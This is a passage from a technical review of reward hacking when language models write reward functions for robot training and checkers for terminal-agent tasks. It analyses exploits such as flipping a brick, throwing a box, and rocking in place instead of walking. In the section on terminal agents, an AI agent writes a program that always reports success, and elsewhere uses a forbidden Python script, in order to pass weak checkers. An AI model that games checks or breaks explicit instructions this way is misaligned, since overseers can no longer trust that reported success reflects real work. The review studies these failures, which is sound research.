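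During development, the team at one point mistakenly measured this height from the brick's bottom face, as DeepMind (2020) later explained in a blog post. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face a full brick's height above the table, and collected the grasping reward without grasping anything. The post describes the reward as depending on the height itself. A reply in the comments on a copy of the post, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, corrects this, saying that the agent received a fixed reward once the bottom face rose above 3 centimetres.

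The correction helps explain the behaviour, because with a fixed reward, lifting the brick higher adds nothing and flipping it earns as much as holding it. At the published weights, a policy that flips the brick early in a 150-step episode and then leaves it alone earns up to about 37. Policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100, but stacking is much harder to discover.

Popov and colleagues note that a real robot would need extra equipment to locate the bricks. The flip resulted from the choice of what to measure, and better equipment would not have prevented it, since the simulator already measured the bottom face perfectly. Measuring the brick's lowest point instead, or also requiring contact with both fingers, would have removed the exploit.

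Generated code contains similar choices. In Zeng and Xu's task of touching an object, the environment's own test checks whether the gripper is in contact with that object. The generated reward instead adds 10 whenever the force on the gripper exceeds 1 newton, whatever the gripper is pressing against. It also subtracts the distance to the object in metres and penalizes contact with a list of other objects. Unless that list includes the table, pressing on the table 10 centimetres from the object earns about 9.9 per step, almost as much as touching the object. This is a weakness in the code, not a documented exploit, because the distance term still makes the reward for touching the object slightly higher and the trained policies did learn to touch it.

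The pushing reward did fail after two revisions, when the policy learned to touch the scissors instead of pushing them. By then the weight on being near the scissors had risen from 0.5 to 9.3, while the weight on the scissors' distance from the goal was only 3.2. Zeng and Xu explain that early pushes tended to lose contact, which lowered the reward. At these weights, letting the gripper slip 5 centimetres away lowers the reward by 0.47 per step, while moving the scissors 1 centimetre closer to the goal raises it by only 0.03. Later revisions raised the weight on the goal distance to 21 and cut the weight on nearness to 2.5, and the policy learned to push. The failure resembles the hovering described earlier, because the distance between gripper and object can be small without any pushing. Published examples of generated rewards that failed as clearly as the one for the Lego brick are hard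 to find.

### The success test inside the reward

A language model could also copy the benchmark's success test, F, into the reward. Ma and colleagues trained policies on F alone as a baseline. Such a policy earns reward only by scoring on the task, so its reward always matches its task score. But any flaw in F, such as accepting a thrown cube, is also a flaw in the reward.

Copying a counter into the reward is riskier. In two of Eureka's tasks, a robot hand turns an object towards one target orientation after another, and F counts consecutive successes. If the reward equalled the counter's current value on every step, holding still after ten successes would earn 10 per step, a discounted total of 1,000 at γ = 0.99. One more success would raise this total to 1,100. If dropping the object ended the episode, the policy would therefore earn more on average by holding still whenever the risk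 of a drop exceeded about 9%. Rewarding each increase in the counter, rather than its current value, largely removes this incentive.

Some systems deliberately build the reward from a success test. In *SEES* (2026), a robot-learning system, a language model writes a function that checks whether a household task is complete. This function supplies the reward and ends the episode. The condition must hold for three steps in a row, which would rule out a cube that passes the target height for a single step. The generated tests agreed with the official ones on 97.8% of frames and 95.9% of 900 episodes.

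These figures are reassuring, but they come from an easy setting. The 900 episodes were recorded from an existing policy that had not trained on the generated tests. A policy that does train on them can be rewarded for reaching situations in which they are wrong. The errors were also concentrated in five of the 18 tasks, where the two tests disagreed on about 15% of episodes (roughly 37 in total). On the other 13 tasks, they agreed on every episode.

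*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) generates whole training environments. A language model writes a reward to help the agent learn and a separate, usually simpler, function to check whether the agent succeeded. Because the check is separate, it can catch a policy that exploits the reward. It protects less well than an independent test, because the same model writes both functions and can misunderstand the task in the same way both times.

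None of the generated rewards that Ma and colleagues print copies a success flag or counter, and no published exploit appears to have depended on one.

### Values that only faulty physics allows

Flipping a brick would work on a real table, but other exploits would work only in the simulator, which advances in small steps and approximates what happens when objects touch. If a robot's foot sinks slightly into the floor during one step, the simulator may correct the overlap in the next step with a force large enough to throw the robot forward. A reward that reads the robot's exact velocity will include this sudden increase in speed.

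The form of the reward function determines how much reward such an error adds. In the Eureka humanoid run described earlier, the velocity term was exp(forward velocity), so its value of just over 200 per step late in training corresponds to roughly 5.3 metres per second. A single step at 12 metres per second would earn about 163,000, as much as 800 ordinary steps. GPT-4's rescaled version divided the velocity by 5 before taking the exponential, so the same jump would earn less than four ordinary steps do.

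Ma and colleagues do not report that the humanoid exploited such an error, and the calculation shows only how strong the incentive would have been. Capping each reward term is a simple defence. Running the trained policy with smaller simulation steps or in a different simulator would expose the exploit, because the behaviour should then stop working.

This kind of reward hacking is the least documented in generated code. The closest case is DrEureka, a later system in which some policies over-exerted a robot's simulated motors, but that problem has more to do with the limits of real hardware than with an error in the simulated physics.

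### Variables hidden from the policy

Suppose the goal is placed at random 20 centimetres to the left or right of the gripper, and the reward code can read the goal's position but the policy cannot. The policy cannot learn to go to the goal because its observations don't indicate which side the goal is on. At best, it can always pick the same side and succeed half the time. Its reward and success rate are both poor, so this is a failure to learn rather than an exploit.

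Zeng and Xu's method could produce this mismatch by itself, because the language model both writes the reward and chooses the policy's inputs, and it is prompted to choose as few inputs as possible. For the touching task, the model left out the positions of other objects but subtracted 10 from the reward for hitting them. In a cluttered scene, the policy could detect an obstacle only by hitting it.

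A hidden variable does no harm if the policy can choose well without it. In the DoorKey grid world, the agent sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares but not its own coordinates. One revised reward in the study by Wang and colleagues gave a bonus each time the agent reached a new highest x-coordinate. Success in short trial runs rose from 29% to 67%, although the same revision removed the reward for holding the key. Seeing walls and doors was apparently enough for the agent to choose where to go.

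In the catching task on which ProgressCounts failed, the generated code measured progress partly by the object's speed. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute the failure to speed being irrelevant to the task. The code averaged speed with more useful measures, which probably led the policy to explore states that had nothing to do with catching. They do not describe this as an exploit. Speed was probably not hidden from the policy, since the closely related block-stacking task gives the policy the block's velocity. Clear examples of generated rewards that failed because of a hidden variable are scarce.

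### Deciding what the language model sees

Eureka removes the old reward and trims the environment code, which also limits what the language model can copy. Ma and colleagues say they trim the code because shorter prompts cost less and fit within the model's limits, and because leaving out the simulator's internals should help the same prompt work elsewhere. They don't list preventing exploits as a reason.

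The filter is also an incomplete safeguard. The code that GPT-4 receives for the humanoid includes the robot's current and previous distances from a target, each negated and divided by the time step. Their difference is the robot's speed towards the target, which is close to what F measures. The feedback after each round also lists F under its name in the code, `consecutive_successes`. GPT-4 is told to use only variables from the code it was given, but it could guess that this one exists.

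Other systems show the language model less of the simulator. Zeng and Xu provide the names and descriptions of simulator functions without their code, and Wang and colleagues describe the environment in words. Withholding code doesn't necessarily hurt performance. In a second simulator, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 little more than a written list of the humanoid's observations, and the resulting reward achieved a task score of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the human-written reward.

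However, a brief description makes mistakes about the interface more likely. Wang and colleagues found mixed-up action numbers in rewards written from a brief prompt. In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward. If the code rewards action 0 as if it were a step in some direction, the agent can collect the reward by spinning on the spot. Some rewards written from the same prompt also read fields that the environment's description did not mention.

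When Python reward code reads a field that does not exist, it usually either stops with an error, which is easy to notice, or supplies a default value, so the reward term silently stays at zero. Zeng and Xu's touching reward, as printed, looks up the misspelt field `ee_reaction_forece`, where the prompt had listed `ee_contact_force`. That lookup would stop the program, and Zeng and Xu acknowledge that a person had to correct code errors in first drafts.

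These mistakes disappeared with the full prompt, which listed all seven actions, the meaning of each observation and the nine fields the code could rely on. Wang and colleagues tested it with three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Automatic checks still rejected 29 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's drafts before training, mostly because the function could not be extracted or the code imported forbidden modules.

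With a single draft from Haiku, the success rate on DoorKey also rose, from 58% with the brief prompt to 79% with the full one. On KeyCorridor, a harder task with a key and a locked room, it rose from 31% to 52%. The full prompt also included warnings about repeated rewards and weak bonuses, so the better description of the interface may account for only part of the gain.

More information does not always improve results. When Wang and colleagues removed a field that described events in words, such as a door opening, success after revision rose from 55% to 87% on KeyCorridor and barely changed on DoorKey. Each condition had only five runs, with rewards newly written for each run, so chance may explain much of the difference. Judging from the generated code, the event descriptions seem to have encouraged overly specific rules.

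The automatic checks confirm that a field exists and that an action number is valid, but not that the field measures the right thing. The force on the gripper was a documented reading, and reward code that named it correctly would still have rewarded the robot for pressing on the table.

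## Policies that pass the success test in the wrong way

A trained policy can get the maximum task score F while doing the task in a way nobody wanted, as the robot that flicked the cube did. Success rates cannot show which policies do this. Researchers have caught them by watching videos or reading an agent's commands, and comparing these with what a person had asked for.

### A package thrown instead of pushed

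In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka, with GPT-5 writing the rewards, on four simulated humanoid robot tasks from *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In one task, the robot has to move a large box about two metres to a target. The instruction was to walk up to the box, stand behind it, "maintain contact" and push it there. A fuller version also specified using both hands and a controlled force so that the box would move smoothly. The policies trained on Eureka's rewards delivered the box in 95% of test episodes, but they threw it instead of pushing it.

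The success test makes this possible. In shortened form, it reads:

```
distance = norm(box_position[:2] - target_position[:2])
success  = distance < 0.1      # metres; success ends the episode
```

The `[:2]` keeps only the two horizontal coordinates, so the test does not depend on the box's height or speed, or on whether the robot is touching it. Because success ends the episode at once, a box flying over the target can pass the test without landing there. The box measures 80 centimetres along each edge, but it is easier to throw than its size suggests because it weighs only about 2.6 kilograms at the density set in the code.

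Lee and colleagues showed GPT-5 the environment code with this test and asked for a large one-time bonus on success, so Eureka's reward probably included the test and its gaps. If so, discounting encouraged the policy to succeed sooner. At their discount factor of 0.98, a bonus is worth about 7.5 times as much if it arrives 100 steps earlier. Any reward given on every step for standing upright or touching the box encourages the policy to delay success, as in the hovering cases. Which incentive was stronger depends on the weights in Eureka's reward, which are not in the paper.

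Lee and colleagues made the comparison with their own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), which uses a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) to identify where each trained policy departs from the instruction. For both systems, they measured success with the benchmark's own test. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rate videos of the final policies on a five-point scale, then rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. They did the same for 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, a benchmark for robot arms.

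| Reward used for training | Humanoid tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | ManiSkill: success | ManiSkill: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Human-written shaped reward | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Success test alone | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The paper's text gives the human-written rewards 0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success on the humanoid tasks, but its chart shows 0.16 and 0.05. The figures in the text are probably mistakes, because the results for the four separate tasks average to those in the chart.

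Eureka's higher success rate on the humanoid tasks comes from pushing a box across a table (0.80 against RDA's 0.67) and basketball (0.33 against 0), not from throwing the package. Neither system ever succeeded on the door task. On the package task, RDA succeeded every time with alignment of 0.67, and Eureka succeeded 95% of the time with alignment of 0.29. The success test therefore scored throwing the package almost the same as pushing it, and gave Eureka no way to tell the two apart.

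The basketball task also casts doubt on the grader. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policies perfect alignment on this task, although they never passed the success test and GPT-4.1 had been told to give the top mark only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Without this task, average alignment falls to 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka, and the gap between them narrows from 0.23 to 0.14. The measure also favors RDA, because RDA chooses rewards by a vision-language model's ratings, while Eureka chooses them by success. Lee and colleagues used a different model for the final grading to limit that bias. The finding that Eureka's policy threw the box depends less on the grader, because the paper includes pictures of the throw.

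On ManiSkill, the two systems performed similarly, and Eureka's success and alignment were equal. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being shorter and simpler, so that numerical feedback is enough. The wording of the instructions may matter as much, because almost any way of reaching a goal complies with an instruction that specifies only the goal. For ManiSkill, Lee and colleagues used the official task descriptions, and the one for plugging in a charger is only to pick it up and insert it. For the humanoid, they wrote their own instructions, which described how the robot should move.

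The gap in alignment is still wide on one ManiSkill task, in which the arm had to stand a peg upright. Eureka's policies succeeded every time but had an alignment of only 0.46. Policies trained on the human-written reward also succeeded every time, with an alignment of 0.96.

### Humanoids that earn a walking reward without walking

The robot that threw the package broke a written instruction, but some policies in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did things that nobody had thought to forbid. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward in the study's experiments, which compared six published methods and two new ones. Most searches trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight. On HumanoidBench, the study used the walking and crawling tasks.

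On these tasks, Eureka and most of the other methods chose between candidates using the *reference reward*, the human-written reward that comes with the environment. The language model never saw the code for this reward. For walking, the reference reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. A total of 700 over an episode of 1,000 steps counts as success.

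Two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies from four benchmarks for *completion* (whether the robot achieved the task) and *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). They saw the clips in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies they rated earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. The study describes such policies as flailing frenetically. Its analysis treats a total reward of 700 as 100%, so 75% is probably 525, and some of the nine may have fallen short of the benchmark's own threshold for success.

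Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the flailing might have come more from the training than from the reference reward. To check, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and another that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. Neither scripted policy involved a generated reward, so the fault they expose must be in the human-written reference reward.

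Hopping backwards can even satisfy the benchmark's definition of walking. Sferrazza and colleagues define the task as keeping a velocity close to 1 metre per second along a fixed axis of the simulated world without falling, but they do not specify which way the robot should face. Rocking probably works because the reward depends on the speed at each step, so each forward swing adds reward that the backward swing does not cancel. The agent that kept turning to face its goal exploited a similar imbalance. Scoring the distance covered over the whole episode would expose the rocking, but not the backward hop.

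The human ratings are limited evidence. Both raters knew the purpose of the study. On clips they both rated, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. There was less disagreement about the humanoid clips, where 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, all given with high confidence. But both raters can have scored only a few of these clips, and most showed policies that also scored poorly on the reference reward, which makes agreement easier. The researchers also picked clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 is not an estimate of how often generated rewards produce high-scoring policies.

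The scripted policies are stronger evidence, because most people can tell without a rating scale that rocking in place is not walking. The problem also varies between benchmarks. Across all of them, the raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion and gave only 11 of these (15%) low marks for naturalness.

The scratching robot described earlier comes from the same study. Its peak force of more than 3 kilonewtons equals the weight of about 300 kilograms. The reference reward for this task includes terms for contact force, but a brief peak may lower the total over 1,000 steps only slightly. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which is intended to reflect human preferences. That reward could have flagged the behaviour, but the search did not use it.

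### A program that always reports success

People wrote the success tests and reference rewards for these robots, but for *terminal agents*, language models that work by typing commands into a computer, a model may write the test too. Training such an agent by reinforcement learning takes thousands of practice tasks, each with a checker that inspects the result and sets the reward. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 14,600 of these tasks, including their instructions, files and checkers. The checker's output is the whole reward, with no shaping and no separate task score.

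Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined agents' attempts at these tasks in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. One task supplied an old program that was supposed to decide whether a version number, such as 0.9.0, meets a requirement, such as "1.0.0 or later". The agent had to work out how the program behaved and write a replacement that could handle comparisons, logical operators and brackets. But the old program had a bug and returned yes for every input. The agent noted the bug after a few trials, then wrote a replacement that ignores its input and always exits with the code for success. The checker gave full reward because the two programs' answers matched.

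The agent's behaviour is partly defensible because its instructions required it both to reproduce the old program's behaviour and to compare versions correctly. The original program was broken, so no replacement could do both. A careful engineer would have pointed out the conflict, but the checker could not reward that.

In a second, clearer case, the agent had to repair a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two data centres, and the instructions ruled out a separate solution in Python. When the C++ program kept timing out, the agent computed the route with a Python script and saved the result in the required file. The checker confirmed that a C++ executable existed and that the file held the right route, but it never ran the executable. The agent got full reward for a correct answer produced by a forbidden method, much as the humanoid got full marks for a delivered box.

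Weak checkers appear to be common in this collection, though estimates vary widely. Yao and colleagues reviewed the tasks with GPT-5.4, which flagged 40.4% of the checkers as too weak to ensure that the agent had solved the task. Ivison and colleagues used a later model, GPT 5.6 Sol, on nearly the same collection and got 76.4%. They then used that model to rewrite most of the faulty tasks and dropped those it could not repair, which left 13,565 tasks. They did not repeat the review on the repaired versions.

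These percentages count opportunities for an exploit, and an agent will not find or use all of them. The two examples are single attempts, so they don't show that training taught an agent to look for shortcuts. Some checkers instead reject correct work. In one task, the stated formula gives 0.664799, but the checker's reference value was 0.664815, so the agent received no reward.

### Which of these cases are reward hacking

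Whether each case is an exploit depends on what people intended and how anyone can know that. The table lists what each policy or agent violated and who wrote the score that counted its behavior as a success.

| Case | What it violated | Who wrote the score |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing the package | An explicit instruction to maintain contact | People |
| Flailing, hopping backwards or rocking | An unstated expectation about how to walk or crawl | People |
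| Scratching with over 3 kilonewtons | An unstated expectation not to hurt the patient | People |
| Always reporting success | An explicit instruction, but one that conflicted with another | A language model |
| Using Python to produce the answer | An explicit instruction to use only C++ | A language model |

The explicit cases are easier to judge because someone wrote the requirement down before the policy or agent broke it. The package policy still has a defense, because Lee and colleagues added the requirement themselves. Sferrazza and colleagues define the task only as moving a box to a target, and their own reward for it does not require contact and even gives credit for raising the box. A throw therefore solves the benchmark's task but not the one that GPT-5 received. It is an exploit relative to GPT-5's instruction, and it passed because Lee and colleagues combined that stricter instruction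 with the old success test.

Judging a policy by unstated expectations risks hindsight bias. Anyone who dislikes a robot's gait can say afterwards that they wanted a different one, and two raters who agree only moderately on what looks natural cannot settle the matter. A reasonable safeguard is to ask whether people would have given the same answer before seeing the policy. Almost everyone would have said that rocking in place is not walking, so the objection to the scripted policies easily passes this test. The objection is weaker for a robot that walks forward at the right speed with jerky arms, since it may simply be walking badly.

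People would also have agreed in advance that a robot should not crush a patient's arm, so the scratching policy is unacceptable. But only a test such as the force cap described earlier could show whether its use of force was an exploit or a harmful side effect.

The score is at fault in every clear exploit here, because a better one would have rated the behaviour poorly. Whether the generated reward is also at fault depends on what the language model knew. In the package case, both are at fault, because GPT-5 had the instruction to maintain contact and still wrote a reward that a throwing policy could satisfy. In the walking task, Claude Opus 5 could have added terms for a normal gait, but the reference reward would still have scored a backward hop about as highly as the best learned policies. The distinction doesn't apply to the terminal agents, because the checker is both the reward and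 the score.

The two faults need different fixes. A better prompt might have led GPT-5 to make the reward for moving the box depend on contact. If the success test had also required both hands to stay on the box, the throw would have scored 0, and Eureka could have rejected it using only the numbers it already receives.

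## What automatic revision repairs

Revision might be expected to remove exploits because a policy that collects reward without doing the task gets a low task score F, so its reward function ranks below any candidate whose policy does better. If every candidate fails, the language model still receives the low score and can write a different reward function.

Suppose all 16 of Eureka's candidates produced an arm that grips the cube but never lifts it. The reflection would show reach and grasp terms near their maximum of 1 and a lift term stuck at 0. A competent programmer could infer from those numbers what the arm was doing.

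This argument depends above all on F being valid. If F gives a flicked cube the maximum score, the feedback shows no error to correct. The feedback also has to show what went wrong, since a success rate of 0 could result from a stalled arm, a reward too weak to learn from, or a bug. The training run has to be long enough for its result to predict how the reward will perform later. The language model also has to fix the fault without creating another. When it raised the lift reward to 500, the arm stopped stalling but began flicking the cube.

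### Diagnosing a reward from a trial run

Wang and colleagues tested revision in grid worlds where the first premise is fairly safe to assume. The environment determines whether the agent has reached the goal, and there is almost no wrong way to reach it.

In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function and PPO trained an agent on it in a trial of 500 episodes. The model then received its own code, the success rate, the mean reward per episode, a list of diagnosed problems and a fixed reminder of common mistakes. After up to three rounds of revision, a new agent trained from scratch on the final function for 3,000 episodes. The results below are success rates over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs with separately written rewards.

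The diagnoses came from the simple rule described earlier, which warns of reward hacking when success is below 20% and the mean reward is above 0.5. The rule depends on the reward's scale, so multiplying every term by ten can push a harmless function over the 0.5 limit.

On DoorKey-8×8, success rose from 58.3% with the first draft to 97.6% after revision. On KeyCorridor, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for a hand-written shaped reward. Revision helped less on other tasks. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a room containing lava, revision raised success from 38.2% to 54.4%, but agents with no shaping at all reached 64.4%. On BlockedUnlockPickup, no method succeeded in more than 1% of episodes.

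One DoorKey run shows how the code changed. It began with the reward for holding the key that made opening the door costly.

| Version | Main changes to the code | Success |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One-time rewards for the key (0.2) and the door (0.25), plus 0.01 per step for holding the key | 29% |
| First revision | Removes the reward for holding the key and adds one for each new highest x-coordinate | 67% |
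| Second revision | Raises the one-time rewards to 0.5 and adds further rewards for exploring | 78% |
| Third revision | Removes the continuing exploration rewards, sets the door reward to 0.3 and adds a check for 60 steps without movement | 99% |

The first three success rates come from the short trials and the last from full training, so the longer run may explain part of the final increase. The second revision also brought back continuing rewards of the kind the first had removed, and the third removed them again.

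The hacking warning probably had no part in this repair, because the first draft's success rate of 29% was already above the 20% limit. No other automatic diagnosis applied at 29%, 67% or 78%. However, the fixed reminder included an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, and adding them was the mistake the model corrected.

The average gains also come from repairing ordinary faults, such as mixed-up action numbers. Wang and colleagues describe the recurring faults but do not report how much fixing each one contributed, so the 39-point increase on DoorKey cannot be attributed to removing exploits alone.

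The gains do show that the choice of reward function matters a great deal on this task. Ten agents trained on the same reward function with different random seeds had success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When the seed was fixed and the reward function varied, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. Replacing a bad reward function can therefore raise an agent's success rate from near zero to near 100%.

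### What the warnings contributed

In the main comparison, the model has two advantages when it revises its first draft, feedback and the fixed reminder. Wang and colleagues separated their effects with two controls. In one, the model received only the success rate and mean reward, with a request to improve a "suboptimal" result. In the other, it also received the reminder, but no diagnosis of the run.

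| Reward used for the final training | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised from numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised from numbers and the fixed reminder | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with diagnoses as well | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| First draft with 4,500 training episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |

Asking the model to try again with only a success rate and a mean as feedback helped little on DoorKey and left KeyCorridor no better than the 11.7% that agents reached without shaping. This supports the premise that feedback has to show what went wrong. It does not test Eureka's reflection, which gives the model much more information by breaking the reward down by term.

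Most of the improvement over the numbers-only control came with the fixed reminder. The diagnoses added 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically reliable. On DoorKey, nearly all of the difference comes from one seed, where the success rate was 1% with the reminder alone and 100% with diagnoses. Without that seed, the two averages are 97.2% and 97.3%.

The last two rows of the table are checks on simpler explanations for the gain from revision. Revision uses 1,500 trial episodes before the final 3,000, so a fair comparison also gives the first draft 4,500. The extra training did not improve DoorKey but raised KeyCorridor by almost 24 points, so some KeyCorridor rewards needed longer training more than repair. Choosing the best of three independent drafts, without revision, produced most of the gain on DoorKey and about half of it on KeyCorridor.

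Combining selection with revision did at least as well as diagnostic revision. In another test, Haiku wrote two candidates from the fuller prompt, and the better one was revised twice using numbers alone. This method reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnostic revision with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Ten runs were too few to establish either difference. The result is compatible with the poor performance of numbers-only revision in the table, because the prompt in this test already warned against repeated rewards.

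### False alarms and noisy comparisons

A diagnosis can also damage a reward that was working. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened on KeyCorridor, where switching off the hacking detector raised success from 71% to 100%. On DoorKey, success barely changed, at 93% with the detector and 95% without it.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt that explanation. The KeyCorridor result fell from 71% to 18% when the detector for learning plateaus was removed. That detector could not have fired, because it required more than 1,000 episodes and the trials had 500. The 53-point drop must therefore be chance, so the 29-point change from removing the hacking detector could easily be chance too. Repeated tests of the default settings on KeyCorridor, with three to five seeds each, gave averages of 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%.

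Raising the detector's limit from 0.5 to 1.0 should also have reduced false alarms, but average success on KeyCorridor fell slightly, from 53% to 48%. Lowering the limit to 0.3 raised average success there to 74%. Success on DoorKey moved in the opposite direction. Standard deviations were as high as 48 points, so these results do not show which limit is better.

The clearest false alarms occurred outside the grid worlds. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that earn reward for running and hopping. Their environments have no success test, so the code recorded a success rate of 0 while the mean reward was around 2,000, and the rule reported hacking after every trial. The language model then removed useful reward terms. On HalfCheetah, the revised rewards produced an average return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for first drafts. Hopper learned best when it trained for longer on the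 environment's own reward. It reached 882, compared with 525 when it used the same number of episodes but some went to revision.

Disabling the hacking rule stopped these false alarms but did not reliably improve either robot's performance. A missing score can therefore misdirect revision as badly as an invalid one, and correcting the diagnosis does not guarantee a better reward function.

### Revision of a better first draft

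The main comparison combined feedback with better general guidance, so Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter test that used the full prompt described earlier in both conditions. They compared each revised reward with the first draft it was rewritten from, using the same training seed for both.

| Model and task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
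| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The full prompt had already prevented many of the faults that revision repaired in the main experiment, which left revision with fewer to repair.

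The lack of statistical significance is weak evidence against revision. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the ten runs by about 39 points each and left the other six tied. When only four pairs differ, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125, even if all four improve. The correction multiplies that by six, giving the 0.75 that Wang and colleagues report. The test therefore could not have detected a benefit confined to the few runs that needed repair, which is where revision ought to help.

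Revision can rescue a run whose reward is clearly failing, but a prompt that warns against per-step bonuses prevents some of the same failures before any training. The experiment reports success rates but not the reasons for each failure, so it cannot show whether stronger models still write exploitable rewards that revision then fixes.

### A sliding puck that stops short

Two Stanford students examined revision on simulated robot arms in a small course project. They used two standard tasks: picking up an object and placing it at a target, and sliding a puck to a target. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, either in a single attempt or through a revision loop modelled on Eureka, and the students tested each final policy on 100 episodes. They also measured the correlation between an episode's total reward and whether it succeeded.

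The sliding task improved most. The correlation rose from 0.28 with the first reward to 0.87 after revision, and the success rate rose from 14% to 64%. On the pick-and-place task, the correlation rose from 0.88 to 0.96 and the success rate from 37% to 52%.

The students interpret the 0.28 as misalignment, meaning that a policy could do well on the reward without reliably solving the task. The first sliding reward was

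r = −(distance from puck to target) − 0.01 × (size of the action).

It is hard to find an exploit in this formula. Moving the puck closer to the target always raises the first term, which is highest when the puck is on the target. The penalty for action is too small to make standing still attractive. A movement of size 2 lowers the reward by 0.02, so ten of them lower it by only 0.2 in total, while getting the puck to a target 30 centimetres away raises the reward by 0.3 on every later step.

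The formula has a weakness near the target. The task counts as solved when the puck is within 5 centimetres, but the reward doesn't change sharply there. The penalty per step is 0.06 for a puck that stops 6 centimetres away and 0.04 for one that stops 4 centimetres away, so a policy that regularly leaves the puck just short would collect almost as much reward as one that succeeds. Without a record of where the puck stopped, readers can't tell from the success rate whether a policy does this or has barely learned to push.

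The correlation cannot settle the question either, since targets at different distances produce different rewards even if the puck never moves. It also depends on how often the policy succeeds. For a success rate p, the correlation equals

d × √(p(1 − p)),

where d is the difference between the average rewards of successful and failed episodes, in standard deviations. If the students computed both figures from the same episodes, d was about 0.8 before revision and 1.8 after it. Successful episodes therefore already earned clearly more than failed ones under the first reward. The higher success rate alone would have raised the correlation only from 0.28 to about 0.39, so the revised reward did separate success from failure better.

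A success bonus could account for much of the rise in correlation. The first pick-and-place reward paid 1 once the object was within 5 centimetres of the target, and its correlation was high from the start. If revision added a similar bonus to the sliding reward, the correlation would have risen even without a change in behaviour. Weak learning is the more likely explanation for the original 14%. The project is better evidence that revision can strengthen a reward than that it removes an exploit.

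Revision had mixed effects on measures outside the score. The share of steps with excessive action fell on both tasks, from 34.1% to 15.5% for pick-and-place and from 15.6% to 11.9% for sliding. Abrupt changes of action became less common in pick-and-place but rose from 8.8% to 14.3% in sliding.

### Rewards that predict success but do not teach it

The students also tried three changes to the revised setup. An ensemble used the lowest of three generated rewards at each step, so that a policy would have to satisfy all three. A KL penalty reduced the return when the policy's choices differed from those of a reference policy trained on success alone. Physics penalties subtracted reward for large actions, abrupt changes and unsafe movements such as slamming the object into the table.

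| Setup | Pick-and-place: success | Pick-and-place: correlation | Sliding: success | Sliding: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised reward | 52% | 0.96 | 64% | 0.87 |
| With KL penalty | 93% | 0.72 | 58% | 0.87 |
| Ensemble | 4% | 0.97 | 52% | 0.79 |
| With physics penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 62% | 0.82 |

On pick-and-place, the ensemble and the physics penalties had nearly perfect correlations with success, yet the policies almost never succeeded. With three or four successes in 100 episodes, a high correlation means little more than that those few episodes received much higher rewards than the rest. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise has a correlation of exactly 1 as soon as a single episode succeeds, but an arm that starts by moving at random may never reach that first success. To be useful for training, a reward also has to be higher for better failures than for worse ones.

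The correlation alone therefore does not identify reward hacking. Low success with a high correlation points to a learning problem. The KL penalty also produced the best pick-and-place policy despite having the lowest correlation in the table.

The changes did not reliably make the robot gentler either. The KL penalty raised the share of abrupt changes in pick-and-place from 24.4% to 57.5%. The physics penalties almost eliminated abrupt changes, but excessive actions rose from 15.5% to 59.2%, even though the penalties were supposed to discourage them. On the sliding task, the same penalties reduced both measures, and the success rate fell by only two points.

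These results are preliminary. The project covers two tasks, and 100 test episodes measure one policy's success rate fairly well but do not show how much that rate would change with another training run. The results also depend heavily on tuning. A KL penalty ten times stronger reduced success from 93% to 17% on pick-and-place and from 58% to 6% on sliding.

### Whether the best reward changes during training

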